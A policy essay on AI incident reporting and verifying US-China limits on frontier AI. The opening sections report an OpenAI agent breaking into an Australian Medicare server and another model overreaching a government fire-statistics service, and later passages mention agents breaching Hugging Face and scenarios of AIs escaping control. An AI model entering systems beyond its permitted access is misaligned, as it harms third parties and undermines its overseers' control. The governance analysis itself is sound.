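On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards broke into a public statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. It was researching medical spending as part of an evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence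 that the agent had seen patient records.

Different rules would treat this case differently.

| Rule or proposal | Would it require a report? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Probably not | No known death, injury or major damage |
| EU AI Act | Disputed | The law requires serious harm, but non-binding guidance adds cybersecurity breaches |
| Criteria of Gomez and colleagues | Yes, as an alert or an escalation | Depends on whether the developer had lost control |
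| Any malfunction that could look like an attack | Yes | A foreign program ran commands on a government server |

The first two rows are based on how the rules apply to similar cases. Fischer and Presta report that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition in the American state laws. OpenAI did report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. However, it is unclear whether the company had to report the break-in.

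The response in the third row depends on what counts as losing control of an agent. If control is lost whenever an agent does something its developer never intended, the break-in calls for immediate escalation. If control is lost only when the developer can't stop the agent, the break-in is a near miss and calls for an alert. Gomez and colleagues assigned only an alert when a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer on its own initiative, which suggests the second definition.

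A second Australian case is even harder to classify. In October, OpenAI disclosed that a model had collected unpublished fire statistics from a New South Wales agency by querying a public service in ways that went beyond its intended use, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026). One government might call that a break-in and another an overly thorough search.

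A better definition wouldn't have brought Australia a warning in June, because neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had noticed the break-in. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August, after searching billions of past runs, and emailed the agency responsible 29 days later. If SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have missed the law's 15-day deadline. The email went to a public tip inbox, where staff found it after almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after it arrived. A warning between Washington and Beijing could be delayed just as long at either end.

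OpenAI apologised for the break-in and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* called the first disclosure inadequate and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with a deadline, covering misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. By November the government planned to require reports of AI breaches and create a regulator, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). A duty to report misaligned behaviour needs no proof of harm, so it would cover cases that the American state laws miss.

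### What rivals could measure in common today

Compute is the easiest quantity for governments to measure consistently. Two governments with the same training records would calculate nearly the same number of FLOP if they had agreed how to count fine-tuning and distillation, though their agreement would not show that the records were honest.

The two governments could also agree on an open-weight model's score in hacking puzzles. Each puzzle hides a piece of text that the model must find, so nobody has to judge the answer. If both governments used the same code and fixed settings and ran enough attempts, their scores should differ by a few points at most. They could allow for this by treating any score just below the threshold as a crossing. The score would still be only a rough guide to what the model could do against a defended network.

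Incident thresholds can work if they refer to plain facts. Both governments would agree that "an AI system entered a foreign government's computers without permission" covers the Medicare case, even if they still disputed the fire statistics. "Serious harm" or "loss of control" would not work without a list of agreed examples.

The two governments cannot yet measure a pathogen threshold in the same way, because the trials are small, the baselines vary and the best questions are secret. They could instead agree on a cautious rule that treats a model as over the threshold unless tests clearly rule out meaningful help. They would still need to define "clearly", and the rule might put many current models over the threshold.

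Shared thresholds for loss of control will take longer to establish, because test results depend on whether the model detects that it is being tested, and nobody has agreed what rate of misbehaviour is too high. Governments can't yet measure against a shared risk threshold, because estimating risk also requires secret intelligence about how many people are trying to cause harm.

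## Verification studies and draft treaties

Even if the United States and China counted training compute the same way, each would still need to know whether the other had falsified or omitted records. How hard this is to verify depends on what the two governments have promised.

### Three deals

The mildest commitment is for each government to tell the other when a company on its territory plans a training run above a threshold such as 10²⁶ FLOP. The other government then has to check that the reported size is right and that no large run has gone unreported.

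A compute ceiling forbids training runs above an agreed size. In principle it needs the same checks as a notice rule, because a forbidden run is a large run that nobody reports. But a government would want much stronger evidence of compliance with a ceiling, because if it missed a breach it might fall behind a rival it believed had stopped. If it missed an unreported run under a notice rule, it would be less well informed than it thought.

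A capability ceiling forbids any model that can do a particular dangerous task, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen. Records of chip use can't show whether a model has that ability, so enforcement depends on sound tests of the models themselves. Inspectors have to know which models exist, get each one tested, and confirm that the company uses the same model that was tested. They also have to look at smaller models, since training compute is only a rough guide to ability.

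Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 specialists in fields such as chip security and international relations. They divide the problem into four checks:

1. Declared work on AI chips happened as described.
2. The declared work obeys the rules.
3. Declared data centres do no other large-scale work.
4. No large data centre is missing from the declarations.

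The second check varies most with the rules. It requires adding up FLOP if the rules set a compute ceiling, but a capability ceiling requires finding out what a model can do, which allied institutes still struggle to measure consistently.

A state that wanted to cheat would choose the method inspectors were least likely to detect. If inspectors have a 95% chance of catching false records but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, a state able to hide one faces a 30% risk of detection, however reliable the checks on records are.

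Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that states can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency. For AI in weapons, however, they expected verification to remain limited even after five years.

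### Counting and locating chips

Most proposals start with chips because they are physical objects that few companies can make. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect this to work for new chips, since governments could, as a last resort, stop production at a handful of plants. But they assume that each government would carry out the scheme honestly at home. China is trying to build its own chip industry, so American confidence would depend on access to Chinese factories.

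Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but its catalogue of data centres accounted for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one trial, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly the power 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips need, but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten add that a state might be able to hide considerably larger sites. Their estimate comes from public research, and intelligence agencies may do better.

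Whether a hidden site of that size matters depends on the ceiling. In training, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 10,000 of them would take roughly three days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, a month to reach 10²⁵ and eight years to reach 10²⁷. Enforcing a low ceiling therefore requires a far better search for hidden sites than enforcing a high one.

A chip register would show a rival how much computing power a country has and where it is. Baker and colleagues consider this information less sensitive than a company's models, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start counting chips now if governments let them in. Chips could also be located remotely by sending them signals from several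 servers and timing the replies, which shows roughly how far each chip is from each server. This would spare companies some inspections, but it requires chips with better protection against tampering.

### Inspecting data centres and checking what chips do

An inspector who visits a data centre can count the chips and install cameras to show that nobody removes them. This is simple and has long precedent in nuclear inspection. But a chip looks the same whether it is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Visits may also reveal a site's layout and security, so Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive sites where possible.

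To find out what the chips are doing, inspectors could use what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting:

1. The company declares each large job and supplies the code, data and intermediate results, without letting the inspectors read them directly.
2. A computer that both sides trust reruns randomly chosen parts of the job and compares the results.
3. Meters measure the chips' power use, or devices on the cables sample the data passing between them.
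4. Inspectors compare the declared work with the total the chips could have done.

Inspectors can tolerate a modest accounting error if the compute ceiling is high. For example, a site with 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can account for 95% of these, the other 360,000 would be enough for about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, the site could hide a run above a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in two months, but would need about 16 years to hide one above 10²⁶.

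The trusted computer would handle a company's most valuable secrets. In one design, the inspecting government supplies the machines and keeps them secure, while the host country controls everything that leaves the room, which would ideally be only a "pass" or a "fail". Harack and colleagues similarly propose a jointly verified data centre for confidential calculations.

None of this is ready for use between rivals. Baker and colleagues list unsolved problems with both meters and cable devices, though companies could add some versions to existing chips. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in less than two years. By mid-2026 there were pilots, but they used only a few racks, far short of a data centre with 100,000 chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's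 work on a system that reruns declared jobs, using a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a similar testbed, in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo builds this hardware and so has an interest in sounding optimistic, but publishing failures would give a rival good reason to trust the equipment that survives.

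David (in Somerville) (2026) argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that, without working verification tools, a treaty that paused training today would probably mean shutting down data centres. David is a blogger who disclaims expertise, but the point follows from the technical studies, because if nobody can tell training from ordinary use, inspectors can be sure only about chips that are switched off.

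### Limits built into chips

A chip that monitored itself would reveal more than any outside meter. It could sign a record of every job it ran, or run only with a licence that expires every few weeks.

Confidential computing, a feature of some chips, could also help verify a capability ceiling. It lets several parties combine encrypted information for one approved purpose. A government could run secret pathogen questions on a company's secret model, and neither would see what the other had supplied. UK AISI has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. If the method were secure enough, two rivals could examine each other's unreleased models without handing over weights or dangerous questions.

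Chip-based verification isn't secure enough yet. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and a rival state would have far more money, as well as physical control of the hardware. Baker and colleagues warn that manufacturers often can't repair such flaws after production. To illustrate the scale, they calculate that replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. At the same price, replacing all 20.2 million frontier chips would cost about $600 billion.

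### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

People who work on a secret project can reveal what no meter would detect, including an undeclared data centre. Governments could start protecting and paying whistleblowers, interviewing staff and using their own spies almost immediately. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

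Nobody knows how well relying on people to reveal violations would work, because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. It might also work better in the United States than in China, because an American engineer could go to the press, a court or Congress, while a Chinese engineer who informed on a state project would risk much more. Washington might conclude that the scheme exposed its own violations more readily than China's. Interviews can also reveal trade secrets. A government that learns of a violation from a spy may be unable to show its evidence to anyone.

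Baker and colleagues count six layers of verification: features inside chips, devices on cables, meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If three independent layers each had a 40% chance of catching a violation, together they would have a 78% chance, just above the 75% chance of detection that deterred an impatient state in the repeated game. But if the same secrecy hid the violation from all three, the combined chance would be closer to 40%.

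The verification studies agree with each other partly because the same few people wrote them. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, is an author of three of those described so far. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, helped to write two.

### Three draft agreements

Researchers have also drafted whole agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, is the most detailed of the three described here. In the same year, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a conditional AI safety treaty that would stop development only if auditors found the risk unacceptable. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed a "pause button" that would work mainly by controlling chips, much as non-proliferation rules control nuclear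 material.

| | MIRI draft | Conditional treaty | Pause button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Approval above 10²² FLOP, ban above 10²⁴ | Oversight above a compute threshold | Ban above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| What stops a project | Its size, or forbidden research | An audit that finds unacceptable risk | Its size |
| Key members | United States and China, then as many others as possible | Governments whose safety institutes run the audits | Countries that make chips and chipmaking machines |
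| Enforcement | Inspection, sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of projects | Institutes can order a pause | Licences in chips, export controls, production caps |
| Non-members | Benefits if they join, pressure and no chips if they don't | Outside the auditors' authority | No chips |

The MIRI draft is by far the strictest. It would ban new models trained with as much compute as DeepSeek's R1, about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but allow people to keep using existing models. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold, but only 18 days to reach the 10²² threshold. The draft would not recall open-weight models that could already help with a pathogen.

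A council, at first made up of the United States and China, would govern the MIRI agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that under a pact between the two countries, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They therefore want every country to join. They admit that their plan would give up useful AI and the American lead, may leak secrets, would hurt industry and would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think superintelligence built with current methods could kill everyone. Officials who think the danger is far smaller would have little reason to sign, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist.

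The conditional treaty requires less in advance. A model's compute determines whether auditors examine it, and the auditors decide whether development may continue. This avoids banning harmless large models, but it depends on both governments trusting the auditors. The existing network of testing institutes doesn't include China, and Washington is unlikely to let a Chinese institute halt an American project based on evidence that American officials couldn't check. The two governments would therefore need to agree on common tests first, which makes the treaty a later step than its mild terms suggest.

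The pause button would need fewer inspectors inside companies. Unless Chinese companies could get chips by joining, however, it would look to Beijing much like the American export controls that China already resents. Koopmanschap and Barten found no provision in the plan for detecting hidden stocks of existing chips. Of the eight proposals they compared, only the MIRI draft would also stop outsiders from renting computing power.

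Four of those eight set a ceiling on training compute. The ceilings range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference, even though all four call for restricting frontier AI. Governments with opposed interests are unlikely to find it easier to agree on a number.

### When dangerous models need less compute

Any fixed compute ceiling weakens as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, as Epoch AI has estimated, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP when governments sign the MIRI draft would fall below the draft's ban threshold in a little over four years. Governments could lower the ceiling, but they would then have to find ever smaller groups of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search for hidden chips to fail before the other parts of verification do.

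Baker and colleagues conclude that compute limits probably can't prevent a particular capability forever. They see verification as a way to monitor frontier AI and gain time to prepare defences before a capability spreads. In the pathogen case, even a limit that eventually fails might allow time to stockpile treatments and screen orders for dangerous DNA.

The MIRI draft goes further and restricts research. Scher lists 28 ways to support such a rule, including resident auditors, automatic review of computer code, pre-registration of research plans and international search warrants. Some have precedents. American nuclear plants, for example, have had full-time resident inspectors since 1978. Others seem less workable in practice. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but no member has ever done so.

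Small experiments are the main difficulty because no known method could reliably detect them. Scher cites an estimate that researchers needed less computing power than eight H100s provide to develop about half the new methods in two leading models. However, many ideas need larger trials to show whether they work, and only tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, mostly because law-abiding companies and investors would leave, but calls the figure speculative.

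If research fell to 10% of its current level and progress slowed in proportion, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by about 10% a year, and the MIRI ceiling would last about 42 years instead of four. Progress might slow less than that, because the remaining researchers would probably pursue the most promising ideas. Scher also expects AI systems to do much of the research by the time an agreement takes effect. AI systems are easier to copy and hide than people, but monitoring them raises fewer privacy objections.

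A research ban would give inspectors power over what scientists may read, write and try. An authoritarian government could use that power against its critics, and democratic governments would face challenges in court. Even a narrow ban would need an agreed definition of forbidden research, which Scher deliberately leaves open.

### How the limits end

Finke looked at major treaties on nuclear arms, warships, biological weapons, the ozone layer and the climate, and found that none states the conditions under which its purpose would be achieved and its limits would end. Some expire on a set date, whether or not the danger has passed. Mostly the treaties describe how a member can leave early.

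Weapons treaties had less need for terms on lifting their limits if research made the technology safe. Nobody expected that of anthrax weapons, so a permanent ban gave up little. A ceiling on AI might mean giving up medicines and economic growth, so governments would want to know when it could be lifted.

Finke compares several ways to decide when the limits should end. A fixed date is easy to check, but companies could spend the last year preparing to race. A period without serious accidents is a weak sign of safety, because the models under the limit may be harmless in ways that the next ones are not. A panel of experts could judge the danger more directly, but governments might reject its verdict as a loss of sovereignty, so Finke's proposed organisation would only suggest conditions. If the members couldn't agree on conditions within five years, they could extend the limits for two more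 years or let them lapse.

Finke sets four months' notice for early withdrawal, which is meant to let members leave before an outsider with newly bought chips catches up. The period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, not on the 12 months that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site would take. Nearly three-quarters of a sample of 86 international agreements had longer notice periods.

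A four-month notice period is right only if members can't tell in advance that the outsider is catching up. If they tracked chips well, they would have more warning and could accept a longer notice period. If construction became faster, four months would be too long. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up.

The notice period gives less protection against a member that leaves for its own advantage, since that member already has data centres. With 100,000 H100s, it could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP about a month after its notice expired. It could also prepare code and data during the four-month notice period, which a ceiling on compute alone does not forbid.

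### Inspectors or locks

An agreement that relies only on inspectors may be easy to abandon suddenly. A government can expel them and put the same chips to forbidden use the same day. Russia suspended its participation in New START without having to rebuild anything first. If locks in the chips enforced the limit, a government that wanted to exceed it would have to defeat the locks or replace the hardware, which would give its rival time to respond.

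Finke describes an ambitious version in which members share the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any member can halt development by withholding its key. Finke relies on reputation instead.

The case for hardware locks is good in principle, but it depends on security that today's chips lack. A state that controlled the chips could try to break the locks in secret, and if it succeeded, its rival might keep relying on them. Inspection fails visibly, because everyone knows when the inspectors have left. Using both would be safer than relying on either alone.

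Locks also raise the strongest sovereignty objection, because a foreign government that can stop a country's AI chips can stop any bank, hospital or military systems that run on them. It might do so in a trade dispute, or hackers might steal the key. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept that risk. Third countries would object to the MIRI draft too, since two rivals would write the rules for everyone.

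Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. They also describe a weaker lock, in which each country issues licences to its own chips and its rival can see the licences but can't refuse them. This would warn each country of a breakout by the other without letting either shut down the other's chips. Two great powers seem most likely to accept this form, though it wouldn't prevent a breakout by itself.

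Each side would also have to believe that the other hadn't built a back door into the equipment, so the two would probably have to design it together. Chinese and Western researchers have begun to discuss this in Shih, Song and colleagues' *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), which covers human oversight, technical proofs and verification built into infrastructure. It also considers how the two countries could develop methods that both trust. Panda's *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026) draws on nuclear history to argue for doing the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. If Harack and colleagues are right that the work takes five years, governments that wait for a crisis before starting will be able to rely only on inspectors, spies and shutting off the power.

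## Surveys, open letters, forecasts and simulated crises

Rival governments can't yet verify most limits on AI, but when experts rated the qualities a threshold should have, they put verification by outsiders first. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports responses from 166 of the 379 experts invited in the autumn of 2024. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Researchers at Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, ran the survey jointly.

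| Statement (shortened) | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |
| Countries should harmonise their thresholds | 1.14 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics and others should set them | 1.08 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
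| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set them | −1.43 |

Most experts agreed that compute alone shouldn't decide whether a model is too dangerous. They disagreed more about whether any threshold should use compute than about any other statement. The standard deviation was 0.97, about what an even split between "somewhat agree" and "somewhat disagree" would produce. Respondents from companies leaned against using compute to select models for further testing (−0.17), while the rest leaned in favour (0.79). Company respondents also leaned against separate thresholds for open-weight models, which the others mildly supported. Only about 25 respondents worked in the private sector, so these differences are rough estimates.

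The experts had no clear view on letting governments set outer bounds while companies choose their own thresholds within them (−0.03). California's law and the EU's code of practice, however, already leave companies much of that choice. The experts supported a pause when a model crosses a red line (1.27), but they gave an average score of exactly zero to a strict ban on deploying models whose estimated risk is too high, mainly because they didn't trust the estimates.

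These answers are weaker evidence of international agreement than the averages suggest. Two people can strongly favour harmonised thresholds while one wants a compute limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and the other 10²⁷. About two-thirds of respondents who gave a location lived in the United States, Britain, France or Canada. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds were a good idea, which may have implied that thresholds were. Respondents also did not have to say whether their own country should accept a threshold that let a rival catch up.

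A public consultation on the OECD's website drew 45 people. Of these, 26 said compute thresholds should only complement other kinds of threshold, and three thought they were enough on their own. At the Paris summit, UK AISI and the OECD brought AI developers together with people from the nuclear and aviation industries. Participants noted that the companies' frameworks cover much the same dangers, but some warned of groupthink. Participants also pointed out that a numerical risk threshold can hide a value judgement, since somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

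### What the public wants

Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that studies technological competition with China. About four in five wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. About the same share thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Gallup didn't make respondents choose between these goals, but a shared risk threshold could force that choice.

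The wording of a poll can produce high support for limits. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults, 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. In a YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults for ControlAI the same year, 60% favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI. Both sponsors campaign for such limits. Respondents give up nothing by opposing a machine that doesn't exist, but a threshold near today's frontier might delay products people already expect.

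In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents thought products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, against 39% of Americans. People who see more benefits may still want limits on AI. Ipsos surveyed people online, and its Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country's population. Chinese leaders also don't face competitive elections, so even a representative poll would be a poor guide to what agreements they would sign.

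A better design randomly assigns people to be told that a rival is or isn't cooperating, then compares their answers. In 2019, Liam Beiser-McGrath and Thomas Bernauer reported experiments of this kind on climate policy in the United States and China, with about 3,000 people in each country. News that other countries were failing to keep their commitments did little to reduce support for the Paris Agreement. In 2014, Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz found that few people in 26 countries wanted their own country to cut emissions only if others did, though many supported sanctions on polluters.

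Voters may be less forgiving about AI, because a rival that ignores a limit might gain a military advantage. An experiment on AI would therefore have to tell some respondents that China had agreed to the same limit and others that it hadn't, and vary how far behind China was.

### Statements by scientists and employees

In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on five red lines, which Schuett and colleagues list:

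- No AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
- No AI should unduly increase its own power and influence.
- No AI should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction or break the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- No AI should be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No AI should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability to cross the other lines.

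The agreement shows that specialists from both countries can name the same dangers without a diplomatic compromise over trade or chips. It also covers self-improvement, for which Chinese officials have published no threshold. But it doesn't define "substantially", just as the Seoul statement doesn't define "meaningfully". The organisers also invited people who already took these dangers seriously, and none of the participants could bind a government.

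In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree on clear and verifiable red lines by the end of 2026. By early December 2026, governments had not agreed on any.

AI company employees published a more cautious statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Their main worry was AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control them, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

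SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories to the open letter on the first day, and the total reached nearly 1,400 by mid-September. None of the companies named in the article was Chinese. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI endorsed the effort in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

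The signatories know the technology and would lose money in a slowdown, so their letter deserves more weight than an ordinary petition. But employees took little risk by signing, since senior executives had signed too, and nobody had to stop work. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the ability to slow down later, not a pause. The letter is therefore good evidence that developers would accept work on verification, but not that they would accept any particular threshold.

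### Amodei's plan

On 12 September Amodei went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must now slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
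2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Then, in November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for American legislation. They include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

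*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports Amodei's condition that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, which makes the size of the American lead crucial. Amodei also thinks companies need "an extra year or two" to reduce the danger greatly, but most 2026 estimates put the lead at three to nine months. If American companies waited 75 days before each of three new generations, they would use up more than seven months, while Chinese companies that didn't depend on copying American models could keep advancing.

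A seven-month lead that grows by two months a year could let American companies delay for seven months now, but for only two months a year after that, because the first delay would use up the lead. So Amodei's plan needs either much tighter controls on China or China's cooperation, and he asks for both. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wants Washington to coordinate with Beijing on safety, but also to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China".

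The two aims aren't strictly contradictory, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on arms limits while restricting trade. But tighter controls make joining less attractive to China. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by Stan, objects that Amodei seeks cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Bauschard adds that Beijing could decide to act before an overwhelming American lead became permanent, for example against Taiwan. Bauschard also asks what leading in AI means, given that one country could have the best model and the other more factories and robots.

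*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei as replying that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that Washington has other ways to restrain China. This argument is plausible for a delay of two or three months, but much less plausible for a delay of a year.

A commentary from the Toda Peace Institute objects that the plan's coalition of democracies would leave out countries that face the same dangers, since a pathogen can cross its borders. Amodei might answer that a small group can start sooner, as Barrett's model of treaties also suggests, but the group would still have to deal with open-weight models from outside.

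Within days, both governments attacked the September plan as helping the other side. Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". But both governments may have been bargaining in public, since within two weeks they had accepted a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

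### The charge of regulatory capture

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, which happens when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. Karpf makes a related argument in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), although he wants stricter regulation. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down.

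The suspicion is reasonable. A common speed limit would protect the company in front, and safety rules with high fixed costs would burden small companies most. Chip controls would also hurt Anthropic's Chinese open-weight competitors, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the Global Times. But some of Amodei's proposals fit the suspicion less well. He opposes giving companies immunity from lawsuits for obeying a federal law, and he wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules. Companies usually lobby for the opposite. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also responded favourably, although by Karpf's account their companies were behind.

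Companies' self-interest is a good reason not to let them write or police the rules, though it doesn't make Amodei wrong about the danger. Amodei compares the outside evaluators to bank supervisors. Karpf replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors matter only because the state can impose serious penalties. The November plan partly meets this objection by giving the government the power to block training. The objection is even stronger for an agreement with China, because Beijing has no reason to rely on evaluators that an American company has invited in.

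### Forecasts of an agreement

Many predictions about AI agreements are not useful because people can't tell afterwards whether they were right. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, thinks Beijing's position "may well change" as Chinese companies see more signs of catastrophic risk in their own models (Leicht and Singer, 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*), but gives no date or probability. The Center for American Progress, another think tank, was more specific when it wrote that nobody should expect the September dialogue to produce a treaty. This forecast was correct but added little, because almost nobody had expected a treaty.

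Forecasts of an agreement depend on what the question counts as one, so two forecasters with the same expectations could give 80% on one question and 2% on another. A question written in January 2026 might have asked whether the United States and China would reach "an AI agreement" by the end of the year. The incident channel they announced in September would probably make the answer yes. If the question had required a published capability threshold, the answer so far would be no.

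Even precise forecasts take years to test. If one forecaster gives a threshold agreement a 10% chance each year and another gives it 30%, the chance of three years passing without an agreement is 73% under the first forecast and 34% under the second. After three such years, someone who had trusted both forecasters equally should favor the first by only about two to one.

Amodei has made a dated forecast about AI's dangers rather than about diplomacy. He worries that within six to twelve months of September 2026, a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Because the forecast is about what AI agents could do, it could be right even if no such attack happens by September 2027.

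Some writers use scenarios instead of probabilities. *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has two endings. The United States and China reach a deal before 2030 in both, but by then AI systems far more capable than people are doing much of the negotiating and have their own aims. A detailed story like this can show how an agreement might fail, but each added detail makes the story less likely to come true while making it more convincing.

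### Simulated crises

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a policy exercise in which teams play governments and AI companies over several imagined years. The teams decide what to research, what to deploy and whom to work with, and they react to events that the organisers introduce. International agreements often emerged during play, but players had trouble making them last. Races were destabilising, stolen technology could change who was ahead, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

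The 43 sessions are less informative than 43 independent experiments because they used versions of the same game, and the findings come from the people who ran it. The designers also decide how dangerous a race is. If each of eight turns of racing carried a 10% chance of disaster, about 57% of full-length races would end in disaster, and players would learn that they need an agreement. At 2% a turn, only about 15% would end that way, and the same players might learn that racing is worth the risk.

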